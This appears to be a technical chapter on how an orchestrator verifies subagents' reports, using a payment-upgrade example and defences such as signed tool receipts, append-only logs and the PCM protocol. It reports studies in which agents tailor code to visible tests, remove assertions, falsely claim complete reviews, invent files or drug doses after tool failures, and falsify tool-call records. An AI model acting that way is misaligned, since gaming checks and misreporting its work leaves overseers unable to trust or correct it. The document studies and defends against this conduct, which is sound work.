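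In one step, Codex CLI reported that all 17 tests passed and the existing tests were unchanged, but only one of the three hidden tests passed. When an agent writes both the code and its tests, the tests may repeat the agent's misunderstanding of the task. Dhuri considers Codex CLI's reading of the rule defensible. Codex CLI's report mentioned the required key, so an orchestrator could have noticed the problem by comparing the report with the task.

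Tests can also miss a condition that matters. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent had to ensure that every database table had the same indexes. Two tests passed, and the agent reported that all tasks were complete. But if a table already had a certain kind of key, the code stopped before checking its indexes, and neither test covered such a table.

When an agent can run the same few tests repeatedly, it may adapt the code to them. Wang and colleagues gave each builder two example cases for every agent it had to build. Eleven builds ended with scores of at least 90 out of 100 on these examples but averaged 9.9 on unseen cases. In one, Qwen3.6 wrote a database agent that recognized phrases from the two examples and ran queries written for them. Its average score on the examples rose from 38 to 99 over ten rounds and ended at 96. The agent failed all six unseen cases, five of them after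 a hundredth of a second with a message that the case type was unknown.

Telling builders to write more of their own tests helped little. Wang and colleagues added this instruction for two tasks, with three builds per task. The average score for translating PDFs rose from 39.2 to 48.9, which is within the normal variation between builds. The average score for making slides rose from 29.6 to 31.2.

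An agent can also make tests pass by changing them. Dhuri's agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, which was expected because the tasks asked for new tests. A narrower screen for signs of tampering flagged 45 steps, in which the agents had removed 101 assertions, the lines in a test that state the expected result. They had not marked any tests to be skipped, and the screen found no case in which the agent's version passed while the repository's original tests failed. Removing an assertion can be legitimate, so these numbers do not show how many tests the agents weakened.

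For the payment upgrade, B has to change some assertions. A test that expects the shop to pass "10.00" to charge() must now expect 1000. B should therefore return its test changes as a separate diff, with a reason for each assertion it removed or changed. It should also list the names of the tests, because the total could stay at 180 even if B deleted the refund test and added an easier one.

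## Claims that a search was complete or that nothing was found

B can only update the calls that C has found. Suppose C reports that the repository contains 14 calls to charge() and attaches the file path, line number and text of each. The orchestrator opens a few, finds them as C described, and accepts the number. A second search later finds 19. The other five are in a subscription renewal script that imports the function under the alias take_payment. C missed them because it searched for "charge(", which does not occur in that script.

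All of C's evidence was genuine. An excerpt can show that a call exists, but it can't show that there are no others, because that claim is about every line C did not quote. The same problem arises when a subagent reports that it reviewed every file or that no page mentions a fault. Adding more supporting examples doesn't prove such a claim, though a single counterexample would disprove it.

*Verify what the agent did, not what it said it did*, from a practitioner's guide to Claude Code, gives a similar example. An agent reports that all 17 calls to a function are in one folder, but a search of the whole source tree returns 23 lines. The guide suggests that the agent missed calls spelled with a capital letter, but the guide's own search is also case-sensitive and would have missed them too. Perhaps the agent searched only the folder it named, or some of the 23 lines are not calls. A mismatch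 between two counts shows that something is wrong, but someone still has to find the cause.

Completeness is easier to check when code can list everything the search should cover, as it can for the files in a repository but not for the web. Wu, Wen and colleagues point out in *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (2026) that checking an exhaustive search requires the full set of answers, which nobody has for an open-ended question. They asked whether the virtual singer KAF had ever hosted a radio show. One annotator concluded that she had not, another found a short series, and a more systematic search found several longer ones.

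An agent searching the web also gets no signal that it has finished. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) write that it has to distinguish "I have not found it yet" from "It does not exist". In *DeepSearchQA*, their benchmark of 900 research tasks, some agents stopped too early and others added doubtful answers to avoid missing correct ones. An orchestrator that presses for completeness may therefore get a longer list without a more thorough search.

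### What can stand in for proof

C can show that a search for "charge(" in every file at a named commit returned 14 lines. Five kinds of evidence help the orchestrator judge how close 14 is to a complete count.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact query and scope | What C looked for, and where | Calls written in another way |
| List of items examined | Which files C says it covered | Files that C listed but did not read |
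| Count that code can compare | Whether the totals agree | Items that both counts leave out |
| Transcript's record of files opened | Which text reached C | Whether C understood it |
| Planted item | Whether C found a known case | Cases unlike the planted one |

When a subagent finds nothing, the query and its empty result are often the only evidence it has. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) treats claims of absence as a separate class. The software that runs the agent's tools records how many results each call returned, and a program accepts "no emails were found" only if the number is zero. Basu tested the program on 200 synthetic answers that reported nothing although the tool had returned results, and it caught 91.3% of them. The program cannot detect a bad query, so if an agent misspells the name of the function it is searching for and the search returns nothing,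 the program accepts the claim.

C can test its query on a case where it knows the answer. If it finds no calls to charge() in the shop's phone app, it can run the same command on the website's code, where it should get 14 lines. If it gets none there either, the command is faulty. This test would catch a misspelling but not the alias.

Lists and counts of the files searched reveal gaps in a search's scope. If the repository has 312 files and C's list has 290, C has to explain the other 22. Some search tools, such as ripgrep, skip hidden files and files that the project tells Git to ignore, so C may mistakenly report that it searched the whole repository. Code can compare C's list with the repository's full file list without a model reading either.

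The transcript is useful because the wording of a report reveals little about how the agent worked. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) had people judge from an agent's text whether it had opened files one at a time, as instructed. The nine raters agreed with each other only slightly more than expected by chance, and the majority recognized none of the 15 sessions in which the agent had complied. A program that read the tool-call log was right at least 95% of the time. The test covered only 29 pairs of sessions, with older models such as GPT-4o, and the raters were not experts. Shin argues from theory that no reader could reliably judge compliance from the text alone.

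A planted item is a known case that the orchestrator hides in a copy of the material. Suppose it puts *k* calls in randomly chosen files out of *N*, and C reads *T* files without knowing where the calls are. According to Wu and colleagues, the chance that C finds all of them is

T/N × (T − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (T − k + 1)/(N − k + 1),

which is roughly (T/N)^k. If C reads 150 of 200 files, it has a 75% chance of finding a single planted call but only a 31% chance of finding all four if there are four. Several planted items therefore expose a partial search better than one does.

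The formula assumes that every planted call is equally easy to recognize. If the orchestrator writes all four as "charge(", a text search finds them all and still misses the alias. The orchestrator can catch that mistake only if at least one planted call uses an alias, which means it must already have thought of aliases.

### OverclaimBench: comparing reports with what agents read

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) used both transcripts and planted defects to test agents' claims about their own coverage. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five scenarios. In each, an agent reviews a collection of files, writes a one-page brief and reports how it scoped the review.

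| Scenario | Files scored | Planted defects | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores and returns full card numbers |
| Review of an infrastructure configuration | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm's response is switched off |
| Release check of a payments service | 221 | 4 | A batch request checks permission for only the first account |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
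| Sprint planning from a software backlog | 519 | 3 | A backup job reports success while failing |

The tasks were feasible. The researchers did not break tools or withhold files, and even the largest collection filled only 76% of the smallest context window among the proprietary models. Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three involving code. This gave 1,140 runs.

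To measure which files the agent read, a program collected the lines that occur in only one file of a scenario, ignoring capitals, punctuation and spacing. It looked for these lines in the output of the agent's tool calls. A file counted as touched if at least one of its unique lines appeared there, whether the agent had opened the file, searched it or printed it with many others. A filename or a command alone was not enough. Text that reached a subagent also counted.

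If an agent had left files untouched, Claude Opus 4.8 compared the agent's final message and saved brief with the list of those files. The model then judged whether the agent had admitted the gap, not mentioned it, or falsely claimed to have reviewed everything.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every file touched | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Gap admitted | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
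| Gap not mentioned | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Complete review falsely claimed | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. Smyth and colleagues call an incomplete run misleading if the agent claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. By that definition, 80.4% of the incomplete runs were misleading, with rates from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

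Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, but they had warned their readers. Many of these admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were harder to spot, so the table does not show that agents that admit gaps are worse reviewers. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when they had not.

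In one release check, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 modules, "not a sample." It had touched only 175, and one of the other 46 contained the only defect it missed. In another check, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but an agent can compile a file without seeing its contents, and Terra had touched only 136.

The best statements specified what had not been checked. In one proof review, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, gave the number it had read in each folder, and named 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap. The transcript confirmed that it had opened all 74. It found two of the three defects, and an orchestrator could have sent another subagent to read the remaining proofs.

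Smyth and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the problem, because graders may give lower ratings to briefs that admit a gap than to briefs that claim to be complete. They did not test this.

### What the rates leave open

The measure is lenient because it counts a file as touched if a run read even one line of it. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read fewer than half of the lines. If "review" means reading each file in full, then more than 67.9% of reviews were incomplete.

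The scenarios are demanding, however. Smyth and colleagues spread the evidence across many files because simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaiming, and they warn against applying their rates to agents' work in general. They also developed the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker. Agents may behave differently if they realize they are in a test. To keep the materials out of training data, the team shares them only with vetted organizations and researchers, so few others can repeat the test.

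The category "misleading" is also disputable. An agent may reasonably rely on targeted searches to write a one-page brief, and some readers would not expect it to list every unopened file. Explicit false claims are harder to excuse, and they occurred in 52.8% of the incomplete runs. The judging model gave the same verdict all eight times for 91.1% of these runs. Most of its inconsistent verdicts differed on whether an agent had claimed completeness or only failed to mention a gap, a distinction that does not affect the 80.4% figure.

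### Requiring or prohibiting subagents

In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues tested whether delegation helps. Three Claude models and three GPT-5.6 models attempted each scenario 20 times with instructions to use subagents for substantial parts of the review, and 20 times with instructions not to use any. The prompts were otherwise identical. All the agents followed their instructions, giving 600 runs in each condition.

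| Measure | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews that falsely claimed completeness | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| Incomplete reviews that were misleading | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegation made the reviews better and, by the published rates, reduced the number of misleading ones from 276 to 183, because far fewer were incomplete. But the number that disclosed a gap fell from 66 to 12, so readers almost never learned when a review with subagents was incomplete.

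The misleading share rose mostly in the Claude models, from 65% to 88%. The GPT models were already at 95% without subagents. Delegation may have raised Claude's share without making the agents less candid, by completing many of the reviews in which an agent working alone would have admitted a gap, so that the reviews still incomplete were mostly misleading ones.

Because the experiment scored only the final brief, it cannot show whether the subagents failed to mention unread files or the orchestrator left out their warnings. Files can also be missed when every subagent reports accurately. If an orchestrator assigns six folders to six subagents, each can truthfully report that it read everything in its folder, even though no subagent read the files outside those folders. The orchestrator can find the missed files by having code compare the subagents' combined lists of files read with the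 full list of files.

### Finishing without a list of what to finish

An agent in OverclaimBench can count the files it has to review. In other tasks, agents often have no such list and have to work out what a complete job includes. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tests this with 47 simulations based on real cases in which an advocate helped a patient get care. To get a patient a walker, for example, the agent has to find out which insurance plan pays, obtain a prescription and place the order. The agent does not see the list of required outcomes.

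Fourteen models attempted each case three times. Reviewers who did not know the results read the agents' closing summaries. Of the 717 summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 (32%) came from runs that had not reached every required outcome. The share of these claims that were false ranged from 12% for Claude Opus 5 to 70% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures exclude the 34% of summaries that described both finished and unfinished work. The first two reviewers agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa 0.48), so the boundary between clear and mixed claims is uncertain.

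The tool for closing a case requires the agent to write a handoff that links each claim to evidence, but false completion claims were still common. An agent can attach a confirmation for every step it took, but if it never thought of a step, it makes no claim about that step, so no link is missing. Vasudevan and colleagues did not test a version without this requirement, so it may still have helped.

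Of the incomplete runs, 71% ended because the agent closed the case with work still open. When the researchers gave two models a verified route through each case, the share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one model and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. A route contains more than a list of required steps, but the result suggests that an orchestrator should include any required steps it knows in its instruction, so that the subagent can report on each one.

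### Testing C's coverage statement

After the second search, C might write: "At commit 7c20e9a, I searched all 312 files for 'charge' and for every alias the code imports it under. I found 19 calls in five files and read those files in full. I did not search the phone app." If the harness keeps its own record of C's tool calls, the orchestrator can check most of these claims against it.

| Part of the statement | Test |
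|---|---|
| C searched all 312 files | Compare the recorded command and its exclusions with the list of files at that commit |
| C found 19 calls | Run the recorded searches again and compare the results |
| C read five files in full | Check that every line of those files appears in the tool output |
| C did not search the phone app | Confirm this in the record, then decide whether someone should |

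The wording of these claims has to be specific enough to test. In one OverclaimBench run, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it had "cross-checked" 240 proofs after accessing 21. An orchestrator could ask subagents to use only terms such as "searched for", "opened" and "read in full", each defined so that code can check it against the record.

Even a perfect match would not show that C understood what it read. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a defective proof, in some runs the model restated the faulty step correctly and approved the proof, stating that it had checked the proof line by line. The harness would have shown that every line reached the model.

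The record also can't show whether C looked in the right places or for the right thing. C reported its first search accurately, so a program comparing the report with the transcript would have found no error. Noticing what the search missed required knowing that code can import a function under another name. The revised search still misses calls where the code builds the function's name while running, and it excludes the phone app.

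How much further to look depends on what a missed call would cost. If the renewal script still passes decimal amounts after the upgrade, its payments will fail, and the shop will lose the money until someone notices. The team may decide this risk justifies searching the phone app, or it may first run the script on the payment provider's test system.

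## Fabricated evidence and records kept by a third party

In the payment example, most of the evidence comes from the agent whose claim it supports. B writes the log showing that B's tests passed, and A saves the copy of the release notes that A quotes. If A had invented the release notes, the orchestrator would still find the quoted sentence on page 41 and accept A's claim.

### Invented files

Agents have invented files in tests where nobody asked them to deceive anyone. Guo and colleagues found that rigid answer formats made agents hide more failures. They also measured how often agents hide failures in general, using 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics that no agent could complete as requested. Eleven models attempted the tasks, and the table gives the average rate across them, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

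| Task | Obstacle | Agent hid the problem | Agent invented the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question from a file | The tools for reading files return errors | 62.5% (27.5–97.5%) | Not measured |
| Answer a question from a file | The file does not contain the answer | 76.4% (55–90%) | Not measured |
| Answer a question from a file | The agent can open only a different file with a similar name | 53.6% (2.5–90%) | Not measured |
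| Download a file, then do a second task | The agent has no download tool | 72.0% (30–97.5%) | 22.3% (5–42.5%) |
| Download a file, then do a second task | The file does not exist online | 58.4% (0–82.5%) | 44.5% (0–70%) |

The averages in the last row come from the eleven published rates. The paper itself prints slightly higher ones (60.7% and 45.0%).

GPT-5, also one of the models tested, judged the answers. It received the instruction, the file's content and the agent's final response, and decided whether the agent had mentioned the problem or disclosed another source. In the third task, an agent counted as hiding the problem only if it also answered from the wrong file.

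The scoring of invented files was lenient. An agent counted as honest if its response, or the file itself, contained any hint that the content was synthetic. GPT-5 often wrote such files but consistently labeled them as synthetic, so its measured rates of invention were only 5% and 0%.

In one case, an agent looked for the dose of the drug Xarelto, and its log recorded "Dose found: None". It then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation. In the most serious cases, agents fabricated whole medical records or policy reports, saved them under the requested filenames, and analyzed them as if they had downloaded them. If an orchestrator compared such an agent's quotations with the saved file, they would all match.

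Guo and colleagues call this behavior deception, which they define as any case where the task looks successful from the agent's report but not from its transcript, whether or not the agent intended to mislead. They suggest that it happens because training favors answers that look helpful and complete, and because a tool error is often only a line of text in a long run, which the agent may treat as a minor setback.

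### Results from 2026

All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and later studies have had mixed results. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents report a tool's failure honestly when they are told about it. Most of the fabrication it measured occurred when the input didn't state the failure and the model had to infer it, as it might if a search tool returned a blank page instead of an error. A harness can reduce this problem by stating plainly that a call failed. But in Guo and colleagues' first task, the agents hid the failure in most runs even though the tools returned error messages.

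*Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) begins each test after a tool call has failed, so the choice of tools and retries cannot affect the result. It still found a substantial gap between what agents reported and what they had observed. The gap was smaller when agents followed a structured policy for reporting evidence, and their answers remained useful.

Long tasks leave more room for errors. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examined 800 runs in which eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, each attempted 100 research tasks. It found a gap between the report and the record of the run in 60.5% of runs, and overclaiming by the agent in 78.1%. These categories are broader than invented evidence, so the rates are not comparable with those of Guo and colleagues.

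METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reports that agents also falsified records of their own tool calls during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An orchestrator therefore needs to know who could have written to a transcript before relying on it.

### Taking the record away from the agent

A test log that B pastes into its report is a self-reported record. The log is an independent record if a build server that B cannot control runs the tests and writes it. Software supply-chain standards make a similar distinction. Under SLSA, for example, the build platform should record how the software was built, because an attacker may have compromised the individual build steps.

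The simplest way to make a record more independent is to have the harness copy tool results into the report. B would give only the identifier of its test run, and the harness would insert the command and its output. If B never ran the tests, the harness would have nothing to insert. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) similarly detects fabrication by comparing the final answer with the step logs. Its program marks a run as fabricated if the answer presents a result as if a tool had returned it but the logs contain no tool output.

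Copying the output protects it from alteration, but B still chooses which command to run. B could run a command that just prints "180 passed", and the harness would copy that line accurately, so the report also needs to include the command.

A stored log can change between the test run and the check. A hash, which is a short fingerprint of a file's contents, can reveal such a change. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 64-character hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If the harness records the log's hash when the tests finish, the orchestrator can later hash the stored log again and compare the two hashes.

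A hash cannot show where a file came from, because invented release notes can be hashed like any other file. It also offers no protection if B can replace both the log and the recorded hash.

To prevent fabrication, the recorder can add a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute. In Basu's system, the harness writes a receipt for every tool call that contains the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the time, the number of results and the code. The model never has access to the key, so it cannot produce a valid receipt for a call that did not happen. In the published format, the code does not cover the number of results, so a careful checker would recount them from the stored output.

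Checking a message authentication code requires the same secret key that produced it, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. This matters when the sender and the recipient belong to different teams or companies. Digital signatures avoid the problem because the recorder signs with a private key, and everyone else checks the signature with a public key that cannot create new ones. But a signature shows only who signed, so if the reporting subagent held the private key, it could put a valid signature on an invented log.

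Individual receipts have another weakness, which is that B can leave some out. It could run the tests three times and show only the run that passed. An append-only log preserves the order of events and exposes deletions. The keeper adds entries only at the end and computes the hash of each entry *i* from that entry and the hash before it:

h(i) = SHA256(h(i − 1) ‖ entry(i)),

where ‖ means that the two are joined together. Changing or removing an old entry changes every later hash. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, uses this formula for an audit log, and a test edit to one old entry broke the chain as intended. The keeper could still rewrite an entry and recompute everything after it, so somebody else has to hold a copy of a recent hash.

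Large logs often use a Merkle tree, in which software hashes the entries, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash represents the whole log. To show that an entry belongs to the log, the keeper supplies one hash for each level of the tree, or about 20 for a log of a million entries. The keeper signs the top hash together with the number of entries. Outside parties, called witnesses, can add their signatures after confirming that the log has only grown since they last saw it. This design comes from public logs of website security certificates.

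*Epistemic Guard* (2026) combines several of these measures. It places a program between the agent and its tools, outside the agent's process. The program signs a receipt for each call and response and adds it to a Merkle log. The receipts distinguish a call that the program rejected before it ran from one that ran and failed. Before a reply leaves the system, any claim in it that the agent changed something must match receipts from the current turn. If B wrote that it had updated four files, the receipts would have to show those updates.

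### Proof-Carrying Messages

*PCM* (Ghosh, October 2026) proposes a protocol called Proof-Carrying Messages, in which an agent sends such records to another agent along with its claims. The name and the basic idea come from proof-carrying code, but the "proof" here is a signed record of an event instead of a formal derivation. The protocol assumes that an attacker may fully control the sending agent.

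At its center is a service called the signer, which holds all the keys and keeps the log. The agent can ask it for records and signatures but cannot write to the log directly. If B wanted to prove that its tests passed, the process would work as follows:

1. Before the tests run, B sends the command to the signer. The signer records the request and decides whether to allow it, refuse it or ask a person.
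2. A separate executor runs the tests and reports the result to the signer over its own connection. The signer marks this result T2, its term for an independent record. If B runs the tests itself and reports the result, the signer marks it T1, or self-reported.
3. B writes its message and attaches the records that support each claim, with the hashes that show they belong to the log. The signer signs the whole message under B's name.
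4. The orchestrator's checking program verifies the signatures, hashes and records. It already has the signer's public key, so it does not need to contact B or the signer.

The mark depends on which party sent the result, so B gains nothing by writing "T2" in its own report. The log stores each call's arguments only as a keyed hash, so B can reveal the test command without exposing the details of its other calls.

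The signer also records approvals given by a person and network connections detected by a separate monitoring program, and both count as independent. PCM has only four types of claim: that tests passed, that a named person approved something, that the agent reached a given internet host, and that the agent wrote a file with particular contents.

### Proven, unproven and failed

The checking program gives every claim one of three verdicts. For B's tests, they work like this:

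| Verdict | When B's claim receives it |
|---|---|
| Proven | An executor ran exactly the stated command, and it succeeded |
| Unproven | B attached no evidence, the only result is B's own report, or the program cannot tell whether the record matches |
| Failed | The evidence is invalid, it contains no matching call, the executor recorded a failure, or the claim itself is malformed |

The program rejects a message if any claim in it failed. If no claim failed but one is unproven, the orchestrator may read the message but should treat that claim as an assertion by B. Separating unproven claims from failed ones protects honest agents that have lost their evidence. When Ghosh removed the evidence from 60 honest messages, the program marked all 60 unproven and rejected none.

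A genuine record can still support a misleading claim, so most of the rules concern whether the record matches the claim. For example, the command `pytest || true` ends with exit code zero whether the tests pass or fail, so an executor could run it and truthfully record success. PCM treats a claim based on this command as failed, even with an independent record. It accepts only commands that begin with one of 42 listed ways to start a test program, and it forbids the characters that would let an agent attach a second command.

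Approvals needed similar care because agents choose the names of their own tool calls. Under an early draft, an agent could name a harmless file-reading call "refund-81-approved" and have Alice approve it. It could then prove that Alice had approved "refund-81-approved", which a reader would take for a refund. The current version traces the approval to the request Alice saw and the call behind it. A recipient can also require that the approval cover the exact action now requested, so Alice's approval of a $5 refund cannot authorize one for $50.

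### The benchmark and its ten errors

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages from runs with real test suites, web requests, file writes and approvals. The 712 false messages included invented events, altered records and genuine records of a different event. The true or false labels were based on what had happened during the runs, not on the checking programs.

PCM rejected 626 of the false messages, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10. For comparison, Ghosh estimated what recipients would accept with weaker checks.

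| What the recipient checks | False messages accepted |
|---|---|
| Nothing, as in the plain Agent2Agent protocol | 712 |
| The signer's signature on the message | 643 |
| Whether the cited records are in a trusted log | 550 |
| Signed authorizations for payments | 504 |
| Payment authorizations, the log and the sender's signature together | 365 |
| PCM | 10 |

The result for the trusted log shows that an authentic record is weak evidence without a rule that connects it to the claim. A sender could cite a real, correctly logged test of one file as proof that another file passed. The log check also did not distinguish the agent's own reports from independent ones.

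All ten messages that PCM accepted relied on stale evidence. In five, the sender cited a passing test run, although the code had since changed and the test suite had failed. In the other five, the sender cited the first version of a file that an agent had written twice. PCM correctly established that each cited event had happened, but the event no longer described the current state.

The overall error rate of 1.4% is a poor guide to how often this would happen in practice, because the benchmark contained only ten false messages of this kind and PCM accepted every one. More of them would have raised the rate. In the payment example, B ran its tests at 14:06 and broke the code at 14:09. If an executor had run those tests, PCM would mark B's claim that they passed as proven.

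The zeros elsewhere also warrant some caution. In the first full run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 false messages, 13 of them for reasons other than stale evidence. Ghosh corrected the protocol, added 47 messages to test the corrections and ran the benchmark again. The final figures therefore come largely from messages already used to find the protocol's faults, and new kinds of false message may reveal others.

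PCM met two of the four goals that Ghosh had set before the first run. It marked as unproven all 72 claims supported only by the agent's own report, and two checking programs with no shared code agreed on all 926 messages. PCM missed the goal of accepting no false messages, and it proved only 76 of 78 honest claims (97.4%), short of the 99% goal. In the other two cases, the agent truthfully claimed to have reached a website, but the site had answered with error 404 ("page not found"). The executor recorded the request as a failure, so PCM rejected the claim.

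Ghosh alone wrote the protocol and its reference software, and he also built the benchmark. After seeing PCM's results, he modeled the six existing protocols from their specifications instead of running their software. All the runs took place on one computer. The study shows that the design can work, but an independent team would need to attack it with their own messages to show how well it resists deception.

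The computing overhead is small. A message with one claim and its evidence is typically 4.2 to 6.1 kilobytes, and one with three claims is 11.7 kilobytes. Checking a message takes about a millisecond. After an event, the sender may have to wait about a second for the signer to include it in a signed version of the log. A team would also have to set up and protect the signer and the executors, and the benchmark does not measure that work.

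### What PCM cannot establish

PCM moves trust from the agent to the signer. Anyone who obtained the signer's key could invent messages, approvals and test results, although witnesses would make it harder to forge the log. Ghosh therefore recommends running the signer under a separate user account, on another machine or in a separate organization. PCM also depends on the executors recording accurately what they ran.

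Ghosh suggests that recipients guard against stale evidence by refusing records that are over a certain age or that predate the last known change to the code. For a file, the recipient can hash its own copy and compare the result with the hash in the claim. Of these checks, only the hash comparison completely rules out a later change.

A future version may have the executor record an identifier for the exact code it tested, which would serve the same purpose as a commit identifier in B's test log. Ghosh also proposes including every record between the claimed event and the message, so that B could not hide a later failed test. This would add about a kilobyte per record.

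PCM also can't prove that something did not happen, because the sender decides which records to attach. C could not use it to prove that the repository contains no further calls to charge(), and none of the four claim types covers a search anyway. A proven claim about tests shows only that the stated command succeeded, and B may have configured it to run no tests. The orchestrator therefore needs its own list of accepted test commands.

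### Valid proofs about false data

A correct proof is only as reliable as its input data. Gopalakrishna examines this problem with zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party show that a statement about a hidden value is true without revealing the value. In his example, a trading agent has to convince a risk-control agent that a client's $7.35 million order is within a $10 million limit. The risk-control agent doesn't need to know the order's exact value.

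The trading agent first publishes a commitment, a string that fixes the amount without disclosing it. It then sends a proof that the committed amount is within the limit. The proof is 608 bytes long and takes about 6 milliseconds to create and 1 to check. If the agent commits to $12.5 million, it cannot produce a valid proof.

But suppose the company's database lists the order at $12.5 million and the agent commits to $7.35 million anyway. The proof is valid because the committed amount is within the limit. Nothing in the proof connects that amount to the database. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap.

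Running the proving program next to the database narrows the gap, because the trading agent then never handles the amount. The database can also sign the commitment. Gopalakrishna goes further and runs the proving program in an enclave, a protected area of a computer whose hardware certifies which program is running. The proof and the certificate each include a hash that links them, so an attacker cannot combine a valid proof with a certificate from another run.

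Gopalakrishna tested this design only with a mock certifying authority whose key anyone could derive, so the test shows that the steps fit together but not that the design is secure. Even real hardware would certify only the program, not the data fed to it. To protect the data, the program would need an encrypted connection from inside the enclave to the database. He describes such a connection but has not tested it.

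The same limit applies to other kinds of formal guarantee. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) uses a proof checker to verify calculations on a language model's output, such as how much of an answer the retrieved documents support. These certificates hold only relative to their inputs, so they will not reveal the error if someone has corrupted the documents and the model consistently repeats the same false statement.

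PCM has a similar gap for research. Suppose A visits the payment library's website, fails to download the release notes and writes its own. A could use an executor's records to prove that it reached the website and saved a file with exactly these contents, but they wouldn't show that the file came from the website. To establish that, the executor would have to download the file itself and record its address and hash before A could change it. The orchestrator would then know what the website had supplied, though the release notes could still be wrong about how charge() behaves.

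## How the orchestrator checks a report

Evidence helps only if it is compared with the claim. The orchestrator can do this itself, leave it to code in the harness, or hand the report to a verifier, a separate agent that did none of the work.

### From cheap checks to expensive ones

| Check | Who does it | What it catches | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the required fields present? | Code | A missing excerpt, run status or coverage statement | Any invented text |
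| Does the pointer open? | Code | Dead links, missing files, commits that do not exist | Real pages that have nothing to do with the claim |
| Does the text or hash match? | Code | Misquotations, altered files, logs from another commit | Genuine evidence that does not support the claim, and invented files |
| Does the evidence support the claim? | Orchestrator or verifier | Wrong versions, dropped conditions, conclusions that go too far | Evidence the report left out, and the judge's own mistakes |
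| Does the command give the same result again? | Code, with a model to read the output if necessary | Invented, outdated or chance results | A command that tests the wrong thing |
| Does someone else reach the same result? | Another subagent or a person | Missed items and faulty methods | Mistakes that both make |

The checks in the top three rows need no language model, so code can apply them to every claim in every report. They should come first because a claim that fails one of them doesn't need the later checks. If a quotation isn't on the page, for example, a model doesn't need to judge whether it supports the claim. The order of the remaining checks is less strict, since rerunning a ten-second test suite may cost less than having a model read a 3,000-line log.

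The errors in the payment upgrade need different checks:

- A quoted the documentation for the wrong version, which only a judge who reads the page's heading would notice.
- B changed the code after running the tests, which code can detect by comparing commit identifiers.
- C missed five calls that used an alias. Running its search again would return the same 14 lines, so someone has to search with a method of their own.

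For C's claim, the second subagent should therefore receive the question but not C's answer or search command, because it might repeat them. Even then, two subagents running on the same model may both overlook aliases. Running the shop's code and recording every call that reaches the library would differ more from C's search, but it would miss any code that the run did not use.

The harness should rerun a command in a clean copy of the delivered commit, because B's own folder may contain files that B never committed. Some commands are unsafe to repeat, such as one that charges a real card.

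A separate verifier keeps long logs out of the orchestrator's context window, but its verdict is another report to check. If the verifier rejects a claim, it should return the line or failing input behind the rejection. The orchestrator can usually check that evidence quickly.

### Finding the records behind a claim

In a long transcript, finding the evidence for a claim can take longer than judging whether it supports the claim. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside a coding agent and turns the session record into a graph. A reviewer starts at a claim in the agent's final message and follows links back to the files, commands and tests behind it.

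Code first copies the session log and divides it into records. A language model then groups related records, such as all the steps in one round of testing, and connects the groups with labeled links. "Produces" connects a command to the file it created, "checked_by" connects a change to its test, and "supports" connects a finding to the claim based on it.

In one example, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks. The function finds a shortest path that visits given points in order. The agent's final message mentioned one passing test run, but the graph showed two rounds of testing. The first covered the ordinary behavior. The agent then considered what should happen when a point is missing, fixed the function and added a test for that case. A reviewer could therefore see which test covered which behavior.

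Kim and colleagues show this example and one other, an analysis of air-quality data. They did not measure whether reviewers who use the graph find more errors or work faster. The upper layers of the graph are a model's interpretation of the session, and the researchers warn that the groups and links in them can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. A missing "supports" link may mean that the claim has no evidence or that the model overlooked the evidence, so the program keeps the original records available. Kim and colleagues designed the program for people, though an orchestrator could in principle follow the same links.

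### When a check is worth its cost

An orchestrator cannot run every check on every claim. A check is worth its cost *c* when

p × d × L > c,

where *p* is the chance that the claim is false, *d* is the chance that the check catches it if it is false, and *L* is the loss if it gets through. The loss and the cost have to be in the same unit, such as dollars or minutes.

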